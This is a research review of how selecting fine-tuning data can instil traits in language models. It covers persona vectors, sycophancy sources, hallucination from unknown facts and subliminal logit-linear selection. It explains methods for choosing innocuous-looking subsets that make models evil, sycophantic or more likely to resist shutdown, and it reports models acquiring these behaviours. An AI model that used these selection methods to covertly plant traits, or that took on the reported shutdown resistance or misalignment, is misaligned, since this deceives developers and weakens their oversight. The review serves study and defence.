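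Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to concentration, the share of the variation in the selected gradients that lies along a single direction. It is 1 if all the gradients lie along one line, and 0.25 if they spread evenly over four directions at right angles. The selectors rank in the same order on concentration and on forgetting. This fits their argument that repeated updates in one direction improve performance on the current task but harm it on others, though a correlation across seven selectors can't establish that concentration causes forgetting. Yang and colleagues also found the effect strongest when consecutive stages had little in common, such as maths followed by code or safety.

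Their main measure, the myopia gap, is less useful. It is the average difference between the selectors' short-term and long-term ranks, divided by the number of selectors minus one. The ranks in the table above give 0.43 for the whole group, but the paper lists a separate gap for each selector, and those figures don't match the ranks. LHAS has the smallest gap, 0.10, although it moved three places, and quality selection has 0.36, although it didn't move at all. The measure also penalises a selector that improves over time as much as one that declines.

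A more serious problem is that it's unclear where the paper's numbers come from. The paper doesn't name the 8-billion-parameter model, lists only "candidate" datasets, and attributes the main results to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", which could mean real training runs or a simulation. Until someone repeats the study on a named model and named datasets, it is better evidence that the question matters than of how large the effect is.

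Its findings also concern capability. The paper doesn't report refusal rates or harmful compliance, and the only safety test it names is a truthfulness test in the style of TruthfulQA. Safety is the last stage in the main sequence, so no later training could make the model forget it. The closest evidence on refusal is the four-task experiment by Bach and colleagues, in which choosing examples with moderate gradients preserved refusal better than choosing them at random.

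## Sorting real conversations by the trait they teach

Most selection experiments measure refusal. Zeng and colleagues also measured sycophancy, and found that it rose when they chose examples by loss or by quality, although neither method selects for it. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers first picked a trait, then ranked real conversations by how strongly each was expected to teach it, and trained models on both ends of the ranking. The main traits they studied were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information).

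### How to extract a persona vector

The method needs only the name of a trait and a short description. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it and set out the steps:

1. Write pairs of contrasting prompts, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait.
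3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that don't show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the internal states at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers, and subtract:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average for answers that show the trait and h̄₋ is the average for answers that show its opposite. To check that v affects behaviour, the researchers add it to the model's internal states while the model writes, which they call steering. Anthropic found that adding the sycophancy vector made models flatter the user and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information.

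### The projection difference

To estimate what a training example would teach, the researchers compare its response with the one the model would have given:

projection difference = v̂ · (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))

This is the full DataShield score with a persona vector in place of the compliance direction. x is the prompt, y is the training response, and y′ is the model's own response. As before, h is the average internal state over a response and v̂ has length one.

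For example, suppose internal states have only two numbers. Sycophantic answers average (5, 4) and blunt ones (2, 0), so v is (3, 4) and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). One training response praises a weak business plan and has the internal state (4, 3), while the model's own, more critical reply has (3, 1). Another training response is a gushing birthday message the user asked for. Its state is (6, 5), and the state for the model's own message is (6, 5.5).

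| Training response | Its projection | Projection of the model's own response | Projection difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise for a weak plan | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Birthday message | 7.6 | 8.0 | −0.4 |

The birthday message lies further along the sycophancy direction than the praise does, but even without training, the model would have written a slightly more effusive message. Training on the birthday message therefore shouldn't make the model more sycophantic, but training on the praise should.

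The slow part of computing the projection difference is generating the model's own responses, as with DataShield. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds with the projection difference, 57 seconds with the projection alone, and 1,170 seconds with a gradient-based method. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 39 hours with the projection difference and nearly two weeks with the gradient-based method.

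### High, low and random samples from a chat log

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of one million conversations with 25 language models, collected between April and August 2023 from a public demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The users knew they were talking to language models, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the paper that introduced the log. Many of them were there to test the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that they tended to begin with adversarial or explicit prompts. The conversations are therefore real but not typical of everyday use.

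For each trait, Anthropic's researchers selected samples with a high projection difference, samples with a low one, and random samples. They fine-tuned models on each subset and then measured the trait.

| Trait | High subset, compared with random | Low subset, compared with random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evil | More evil | Typically less |
| Sycophancy | More sycophantic | Typically less |
| Hallucination | More hallucination | Typically less |

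This tests selection directly, because all the responses, including the random samples used for comparison, came from the same log. The result is more reliable for the high subsets, since the low subsets usually, but not always, had the opposite effect.

To check whether the high subsets simply contained the worst replies in the log, the researchers had a language model remove samples that openly showed the trait before they ranked the rest. The pattern remained. Some of the high-scoring samples that passed this filter involved requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. Others were answers to underspecified questions, which promoted hallucination. An answer that guesses what the user meant can look helpful on its own, but a model trained on many such answers may learn to guess.

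Some examples with the trait may have passed the filter. Suppose 5% of a million replies are sycophantic and the judge catches 90% of them. The 5,000 it misses make up only about 0.5% of the filtered pool, but a good ranking could place them all at the top, so a selected subset of 5,000 could be entirely sycophantic. A judge's filter is therefore a weak safeguard when a selector then picks from the extreme end of a very large pool.

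The age of the log may matter too. Chatbots from 2023 wrote the replies, and both models studied, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are newer. If an older chatbot invented an answer where Llama 3.1 would not have, the projection difference should be high. The ranking for hallucination may therefore partly sort replies by which of the 25 chatbots wrote them.

Kowal and colleagues used another collection of real conversations, the human-written OpenAssistant dataset. They ranked its English examples by their predicted contribution to the trait "evil", then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model on the safest ones.

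| Training data | Evil score (0–100) | Instruction-following score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| Safest 5%, by projection alone | 0.8 | 67 |
| Whole English set | 2.3 | 67 |

The model trained on the small subset followed instructions just as well and showed less of the trait. But the model's evil score generally rose with the amount of data, so some of the 1.5-point gap may come from training on less data. Projection alone gave the best overall results, although it leaves out what the model would have said. A base model's own replies are often poor, and subtracting them may have added more noise than information.

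### Purpose-written datasets are a different test

Anthropic's researchers also generated datasets designed to produce bad traits. One consists of maths questions with wrong answers, and training on it made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Across these datasets, the average projection difference predicted how strongly a model would show each trait after training.

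Those experiments change what the responses say instead of choosing among existing ones. They also make prediction easier, because the datasets differ far more than two subsets of one chat log usually would. A score that works on these datasets might fail to rank ordinary conversations, so the chat-log experiment was needed.

### Moving along a direction the model already has

The proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning moves a model along a trait direction it already has. Suppose a subset contains 1,000 flattering replies on different subjects. The model could learn each reply separately, or it could shift slightly towards flattery in general, which would make all 1,000 more probable at once. Averaging the gradients favours the general shift, because the parts specific to each reply partly cancel out and the shared part accumulates. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the same explanation for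 why models trained on insecure code become broadly malicious, namely that moving along the "evil" direction is the more efficient solution.

There is good evidence that the directions exist beforehand. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from copies of OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest vectors differed considerably from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine of about 0.3, but unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

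Anthropic's researchers also added the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's internal states while fine-tuning on the purpose-written data, then removed it after training. The model acquired much less of the trait and lost little or no general ability. They explain that training no longer had to shift the model towards the trait to fit the data, because the added vector had already done so. Another possibility is that the model learned to counteract the vector, in which case removing it would push the model away from the trait.

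Kowal and colleagues connect the projection difference to the one-step rule. One training step on example z changes the projection of the model's internal state on some other prompt by about

−η v̂ · M ∇ₕℓ(z)

where ∇ₕℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state on z, and the matrix M describes how far a parameter change that moves the internal state on z also moves it on the other prompt. Two simplifications turn this into the projection difference:

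- Replace M with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the internal states on both prompts move together.
- Replace −∇ₕℓ(z) with the gap between the internal states for the training response and for the model's own response.

The assumption about M is least plausible when the training examples have little in common with the test questions. Kowal and colleagues' results fit this. They mixed equal numbers of good and bad purpose-written answers, removed the examples that scored highest for a trait, and retrained. For the trait "evil", projection scores worked well when the bad answers were opinions or medical advice, but less reliably when the bad answers contained mistakes in school maths.

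*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how closely parameter changes followed the direction that would most quickly make the starting model misaligned. The first training step on harmless chat followed that direction more closely than the first step on insecure code did. The total change that produced a broadly misaligned model was closer to perpendicular to that direction than either first step was. So even if training uses a direction that already exists, the first gradient may not show which data will push the model along it.

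### What the correlation proves

The projection difference correlates with the trait across datasets, so it is useful for prediction. This doesn't show that moving along the vector causes the trait, because datasets of good and bad medical advice also differ in accuracy, confidence and tone.

The chat-log experiment supports a stronger conclusion because the researchers decided which samples each model saw. Training on the high-scoring samples, as a group, caused more of the trait than training on random ones. But not every high-scoring sample necessarily contributed, and the vector may not capture the feature that mattered. For instance, if the high-sycophancy subset contained many roleplay conversations, the model might have become more agreeable because it learned to play along with any scenario. Comparing the high-scoring samples with random ones that have the same mix of topics and lengths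 would help separate these explanations.

The ranking and the trained model's score may also agree because both depend on a judge model. A judge model helps choose the answers that define the vector, and a judge model also scores the trained model. If the judging in both steps counts a warm tone as sycophancy, the vector will partly represent warmth, the ranking will favour warm replies, and the trained model will score as more sycophantic even if it corrects mistakes as often as before.

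Ranking examples may not require a model's internal states. In experiments on harmful advice, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some examples contributed much more than others to broad misalignment, and that a harmfulness score that didn't use the model's internals could also identify them. Scores based on a model's internals worked best for filtering data for that same model. Similarly, the harmless examples that He and colleagues selected with one model did less damage in other models than in the model used to select them.

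### Is preference data to blame for sycophancy?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference optimisation, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Of the three benchmarks it used, SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT covers validation, evasive advice and acceptance of the user's framing. The table gives sycophancy rates in per cent.

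| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
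| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. By the end of SFT, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference optimisation. This is good evidence that preference optimisation isn't the only cause. The effect of SFT depended on the benchmark. After SFT, models were less likely than before to give up a correct answer, but more likely to validate users and side with their opinions.

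Yang, Zehr and colleagues then scored the training data. They built a sycophancy direction for each model from 450 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of someone who states an opinion. The direction is the average difference between the internal states for the answer that agrees with the person and for the one that disagrees. They scored each training example by

(h − μ) · v̂

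where h is its average internal state and μ is the average over all the training data they scored. This isn't the projection difference, because it compares an example with the rest of the data and not with the model's own answer. It would rank the birthday message above the praise for the weak plan.

| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | Preferred minus rejected answers | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
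| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 7 |

SFT and preference data have similar average scores, but the models saw far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang, Zehr and colleagues therefore conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy in SFT. But comparing the number of examples treats an SFT example and a preference pair as equally influential. Preference optimisation trains on the contrast between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in every family. Preference data therefore do favour the sycophancy direction, although they had little effect on the benchmarks.

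The high-scoring data also don't look especially sycophantic. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle, and a typical response explains how to calculate the average. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones are drier and more factual. The direction may reflect style as well as sycophancy.

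Their checks on the direction gave mixed results. Adding it to a model's internal states raised a judge's sycophancy score by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. The researchers also scored the data with each family's base model, using that model's own direction. The two rankings of datasets had a correlation of 0.91 for OLMo 3 but only 0.18 for Tülu 3, so Tülu 3's ranking depended heavily on which version of the model produced it.

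They also didn't retrain any model without the high-scoring datasets, and they acknowledge that the scores don't establish a cause. Their stage-by-stage measurements show that SFT deserves attention, but they don't show that leaving out the problems about Mr. Johnson would make a model less sycophantic.

### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Selection can also make a model less truthful when every training response is correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used short factual questions, such as where a town is, and Google's PaLM 2-S base model. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16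 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the facts into four groups:

- Highly known: the most probable answer is always correct.
- Maybe known: it is correct in some of the ten cases.
- Weakly known: it is never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is ever correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets, each drawn from a single group, and on a set with the pool's natural mix as a random baseline. The table gives accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point (usually after five to ten passes) and after 50 passes.

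| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

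After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got wrong nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The size of the set and the form of the questions were the same throughout, so the choice of facts caused the drop. This was an extreme case. In the natural mix, where 36% of the facts were unknown, accuracy fell by less than two points between the early stop and 50 passes. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. The best facts to train on were those the model only sometimes got right.

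Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when they trained only on known facts.

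The later work also changes the explanation. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowing, partly because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places belong to, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and codes by at most four. A habit of guessing should have developed with either kind of name. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. However, they tested only places and countries, and a model might treat questions about codes as a separate task, so a habit of guessing could still contribute to the damage from ordinary data.

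*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the model from forgetting them as it learned new ones. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The penalty cut forgetting from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, where facts are incidental, ordinary training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 with the penalty.

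Selecting data without checking facts could cause the same problem. A response that states an unknown fact is hard for the model to predict, so selecting by high loss should tend to pick it. This may be one reason Zeng and colleagues' loss-selected model was less truthful than the random baseline, although they didn't measure how many unknown facts each subset contained.

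## Subsets that carry a trait no single example shows

Even after filtering, some of the chat-log replies in Anthropic's experiment hinted at the trait they taught. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) looked for subsets whose examples seem unrelated to the trait. In one case, they trained a model on examples chosen from a dataset that contained no Spanish, and the model answered in Spanish.

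Aden-Ali and colleagues build on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to tell a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it write lists of random-looking numbers. After fine-tuning on those lists, another copy of the same model was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference could affect every number the teacher wrote, whereas Aden-Ali and colleagues used existing responses, so the trait could affect only which ones they kept.

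### The selection score

Their method, logit-linear selection, needs a system prompt s that describes the trait and a model to do the scoring. For an instruction p with response r, the score is

score(p, r) = log Pr[r | s, p] − log Pr[r | p]

The score is the amount by which the system prompt raises the log-probability of the existing response. A score of 0.1 means the prompt makes the response about 10% more probable. Computing it takes two forward passes and no gradients. Persona vectors can rank the same data by trait, but they require access to the model's internal states, while this score uses only its output probabilities.

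The main experiments use preference data, in which each instruction has a chosen response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The score for a pair is the difference between the two responses' scores:

score(p, r⁺, r⁻) = score(p, r⁺) − score(p, r⁻)

Suppose a system prompt about loving owls raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −40.0 to −39.2 and lowers that of the rejected response from −35.0 to −35.5. The pair's score is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The rejected response is more probable with or without the prompt, but this doesn't affect the score, which measures only the change. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides for a reading group, the selector then adjusts each score for response length, discards negative scores and keeps a fixed fraction of the data, taking the highest scores first.

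The researchers train on the selected pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[h(r⁺) − h(r⁻)])

Here h(r) is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. DPO makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. In the selected pairs, the system prompt would also have raised the chosen response's relative probability, so training shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction as the prompt would have.

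### Elephants, Spanish and an evil ruler

The pool was Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. OLMo 2 7B scored the pairs, and Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the top tenth. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors, describes tests of three kinds of behaviour:

| System prompt used for scoring | Examples removed from the pool | Measure after training |
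| --- | --- | --- |
| Love a certain animal and bring it up in everything | All that mention the animal | Answers that mention the animal |
| Reply only in a certain language | All that aren't in English | Answers in that language |
| Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Those directly related to the prompt | Answers that a judge model calls misaligned |

For the animal and language tests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge questions. They tested the trained models without the system prompt, and all three kinds of behaviour appeared. Asked about personal budgeting, one model compared finances to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. Another, asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, proposed punishing dissent and rewriting public narratives. That question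 casts the model as a ruler, so a despotic answer is less surprising than it would be to an ordinary question.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same subsets also produced the effect in models with different architectures that were not used to choose the data.

The filters show that the model didn't simply copy the target word or language, but the examples could still be related to the trait. A pool without the word "elephant" may still contain pairs about safaris, ivory or zoos, and these would tend to score higher. A random subset with the same mix of topics would show how much these indirect associations contribute.

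### An independent replication

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the method with two other traits, sycophancy and a desire to harm people. They started with 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to score them, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs for each trait. They then trained five models on each subset and on 25,000 random pairs.

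The sycophancy test consisted of 500 factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. The score is the model's accuracy when the suggestion is right minus its accuracy when it is wrong, so a model that ignores suggestions scores zero. The misalignment test consisted of 35 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than both the starting model and models trained on random pairs. This was also true of models unrelated to the one that scored the pairs.

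This experiment isolates the effect of selection unusually well. Hu and colleagues excluded responses shorter than 20 tokens and cut the rest to their first 20, so the selected and random subsets had the same number of pairs and response tokens, and the models trained on them received the same number of updates. Response length therefore can't explain the result, though it might explain the results of several of the refusal experiments.

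It is weaker evidence that the trait was hidden. Hu and colleagues describe removing duplicates and responses of unsuitable length, but not openly sycophantic responses, so some of the chosen responses may have begun by praising the user.

### Log-probabilities as a table of vectors

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a hypothesis about the structure of a model's probabilities. Imagine a table with one row for every possible system prompt and one column for every possible pair of instruction and response. Each cell holds the log-probability of that response to that instruction under that system prompt. The hypothesis is that this enormous table has approximately low rank, which means that a short list of numbers for each row and another for each column are enough to reconstruct the cells:

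log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is the vector for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is the vector for the instruction and response. Shetty suggests thinking of vectors with about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

For example, suppose vectors have two entries. The vector for having no system prompt is (1, 0), and the vector for the prompt about loving owls is (1, 0.5). An answer that names the owl as a favourite animal has the vector (−6, 8), and a list of random numbers has (−20, 0.2). The dot products give these log-probabilities:

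| System prompt | Answer naming the owl | List of numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −6.0 | −20.0 |
| Loves owls | −2.0 | −19.9 |

The trait is now a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(none) = (0, 0.5), and an example's selection score is approximately v · ψ(p, r). The score is 4 for the answer about owls and 0.1 for the numbers. The numbers don't mention owls, but they still have a small positive component along v.

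SFT maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the training responses, without a system prompt. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) rewrite that sum as

Σ log Pr[rᵢ | pᵢ] ≈ φ′(none) · Σ ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)

where φ′(none) is the fine-tuned model's vector for having no system prompt. If the example vectors stay fixed, training can raise the sum only by moving φ′(none) towards the total of those vectors. If that total points partly along v, the model moves towards the state the system prompt would have put it in, and behaves somewhat as though the prompt were there.

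This also explains the original owl experiment. The teacher wrote its numbers under the system prompt, so the prompt must make them more probable on average. Their average score is the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted models, which is never negative. The numbers therefore favoured the owl direction without any selection.

### How tiny correlations add up

Suppose each example is a vector of length one pointing in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along the trait direction will typically be about 0.01, positive or negative. If a selector keeps the tenth of a large pool with the highest components, the average component among the selected examples is about 0.0175. Each selected example is still at about 89 degrees to the trait direction, almost a right angle.

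The sum of n such examples has a component of 0.0175n along the trait direction. In the other directions, the examples partly cancel, so the sum's length there grows only as the square root of n.

| Selected examples | Total along the trait | Total in other directions | Cosine with the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0175 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 32 | 0.48 |
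| 10,000 | 175 | 100 | 0.87 |

With 10,000 selected examples, the total is only 30 degrees from the trait direction. With 10,000 random examples, the total's component along the trait would be about 1, positive or negative, and its cosine with the trait direction would be about 0.01. Reading the selected examples one at a time corresponds to the first row of the table, while training the model on all of them is closer to the last row.

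The calculation depends on the other directions cancelling, and in real data many of them don't. Suppose every response is also polite, which adds a component of 0.1 in a politeness direction. Over 10,000 examples these components add up to 1,000, compared with 175 along the trait. The cosine with the trait then falls from 0.87 to 0.17, and the model would mainly become more polite.

Preference pairs reduce this problem. The vector for a pair is ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻), so whatever the two responses have in common cancels out. When He and colleagues subtracted similarity to safe answers, the 2024 gradient ranking of harmless examples improved, probably for a similar reason.

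Aden-Ali and colleagues say that the method also applies to SFT data but may work less well there, because SFT datasets are often less diverse and their examples are all meant to teach some other behaviour.

### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

The low-rank hypothesis has good direct support. Golowich, Liu and Shetty tested a range of models in 2025 and found that the error of the approximation falls steadily as the vectors get longer. The pattern persisted when they made the table up to 16 times larger. It was absent from untrained models and developed early in pretraining. According to the Stanford slides, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the tables of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% of their overall size.

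Even so, an error of 1% may be too large. In the example above, the list of numbers has a log-probability of −20, and the system prompt changes it by 0.1, or 0.5%. An approximation that reproduces the whole table very well could therefore get most of these small differences wrong. This doesn't affect the selector, which computes the scores directly from the model, but the explanation of why the trait spreads to new questions relies on the approximation.

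The explanation also assumes that fine-tuning changes φ and leaves ψ almost unchanged. Syla and Li call this a working hypothesis. A researcher could test it by fitting both sets of vectors before and after training and comparing how much each set changed.

Shetty's theorem assumes that the scoring model is close to the model being trained and that the vectors ψ are fixed. Under these assumptions, if a model nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs, the change in its preferences will correlate with the effect of the system prompt across the pairs in the dataset. The theorem doesn't give the size of the change in behaviour, such as how often a model will mention elephants.

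The theory also assumes that different models share roughly the same ψ, which would explain why the subsets work on other models. The transfer between model families supports this assumption, but subliminal learning from numbers is evidence against it as a general rule. Anthropic reports that in the original experiments, a trait didn't reliably pass between models built on different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. If all models shared the same vectors for all texts, lists of numbers should have passed on traits as reliably as ordinary prose. Perhaps models represent ordinary text similarly because they learned from similar text, but represent strings of random numbers differently.

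Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* offers an explanation of subliminal learning. A model's output layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions. Making "owl" more probable then also makes certain numbers more probable, and vice versa. Which tokens are entangled in this way could easily differ between models, which would fit the poor transfer of subliminal learning between them.

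Some evidence suggests that the number experiments and the selected pairs work differently. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* tuned LoRA training the same way for both. A higher rank, which makes the matrices LoRA adds larger, weakened the transfer of a trait from numbers but strengthened it from pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. However, the numbers were SFT data and the pairs were preference data, so the training method may explain the difference.

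*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* raises the more general worry that researchers may favour linear explanations because linear structure is easy to look for. It also describes subliminal learning as fragile. For example, GPT-4.1 nano acquired a preference for sequoias from number sequences but not from code.

### Selecting 150 instruction examples

The best evidence on SFT data comes from Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight target behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, encouraging self-harm, talking like someone from the nineteenth century and recommending academic careers. They used four methods to create small SFT datasets that would induce each behaviour without appearing to. One was the SFT version of logit-linear selection.

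For each behaviour, they took 50,000 rows of the Tulu 3 SFT data and removed any that contained telltale keywords. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored the rest, and they kept the 150 rows with the highest scores per token. They then fine-tuned the same model on those rows with LoRA and had a judge model score its answers to between 75 and 96 test prompts. A dataset passed if at least three answers showed the behaviour and its rate was above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning.

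Four of the eight selected datasets passed. Ye and colleagues had expected a weak result, because the method was designed for preference data.

The result is hard to interpret. Some of the four successes could be effects of fine-tuning in general, because the comparison is with the untrained model and not with a model trained on 150 random rows. Ye and colleagues found that most of their datasets induced more than one behaviour. In a sample of 64 datasets, 67% made the model resist shutdown more often, whatever behaviour they were meant to induce. The researchers believe that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. When the researchers repeated the training, some datasets lost their effect.

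However, 150 rows is very few for a method that adds up weak signals. In the idealised calculation above, the best 150 of 50,000 examples would have an average component of 0.03 along the trait, and their total would have a cosine of 0.35 with it. The best 5,000 would have a lower average but a cosine of 0.78. A fairer test of selection on SFT data would keep several thousand rows and compare them with random subsets of the same size, over several seeds.

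### Could a reader foresee the effect?

Ye and colleagues' whole collection contains 6,575 datasets that passed their tests, and all but the four selected ones contain responses that a model wrote or rewrote for the purpose:

| How the datasets were made | Number that passed |
| --- | --- |
| A model wrote examples to a specification, which an evolutionary search improved | 2,235 |
| A model trained to induce the behaviour rewrote existing responses | 882 |
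| A model told to hold the trait answered ordinary prompts, and filters removed answers that hinted at it | 3,454 |
| Logit-linear selection | 4 |

To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and showed each nine datasets. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open all 150, and chose which of the eight behaviours the dataset would induce. One of the nine datasets openly showed its behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. That left 168 predictions from 21 people on the other eight datasets.

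In 63% of cases, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset induced. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets induced several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, scored 86%.

Ye and colleagues adopted this way of scoring after the study, when they discovered how many datasets had multiple effects. Someone who answered "resistance to shutdown" every time would have scored 67%, slightly more than the human experts, because 67% of the datasets induced it. The scoring also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour.

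Counting only the intended behaviour gives a clearer comparison:

| | Any induced behaviour | Intended behaviour only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

By this measure the researchers still did only a little better than chance, while the model identified more than half of the hidden behaviours. A model that reads the data therefore seems to be a much better check than a person who spends a few minutes on it (a median of 2.6 per dataset).

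The task was harder than a developer's in one respect, because the evolutionary search had favoured datasets whose effects a judge model considered unlikely, so these were partly designed to be hard for a reader to predict. But participants also had help that a developer wouldn't, since they knew that each dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list of eight possible side effects. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest up to four side effects without a list, none of its suggestions matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the collection. Since almost none of the datasets were made by selection, the study can't show how predictable the effects of an ordinary selector are.

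The datasets with the most surprising effects were also the least consistent across models. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset. Of the datasets whose behaviour the automated auditors identified, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose behaviour no auditor identified. Some of the effects that are hardest to foresee may depend on quirks of one model, which reading the data would not reveal.

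### Recovering the trait as text

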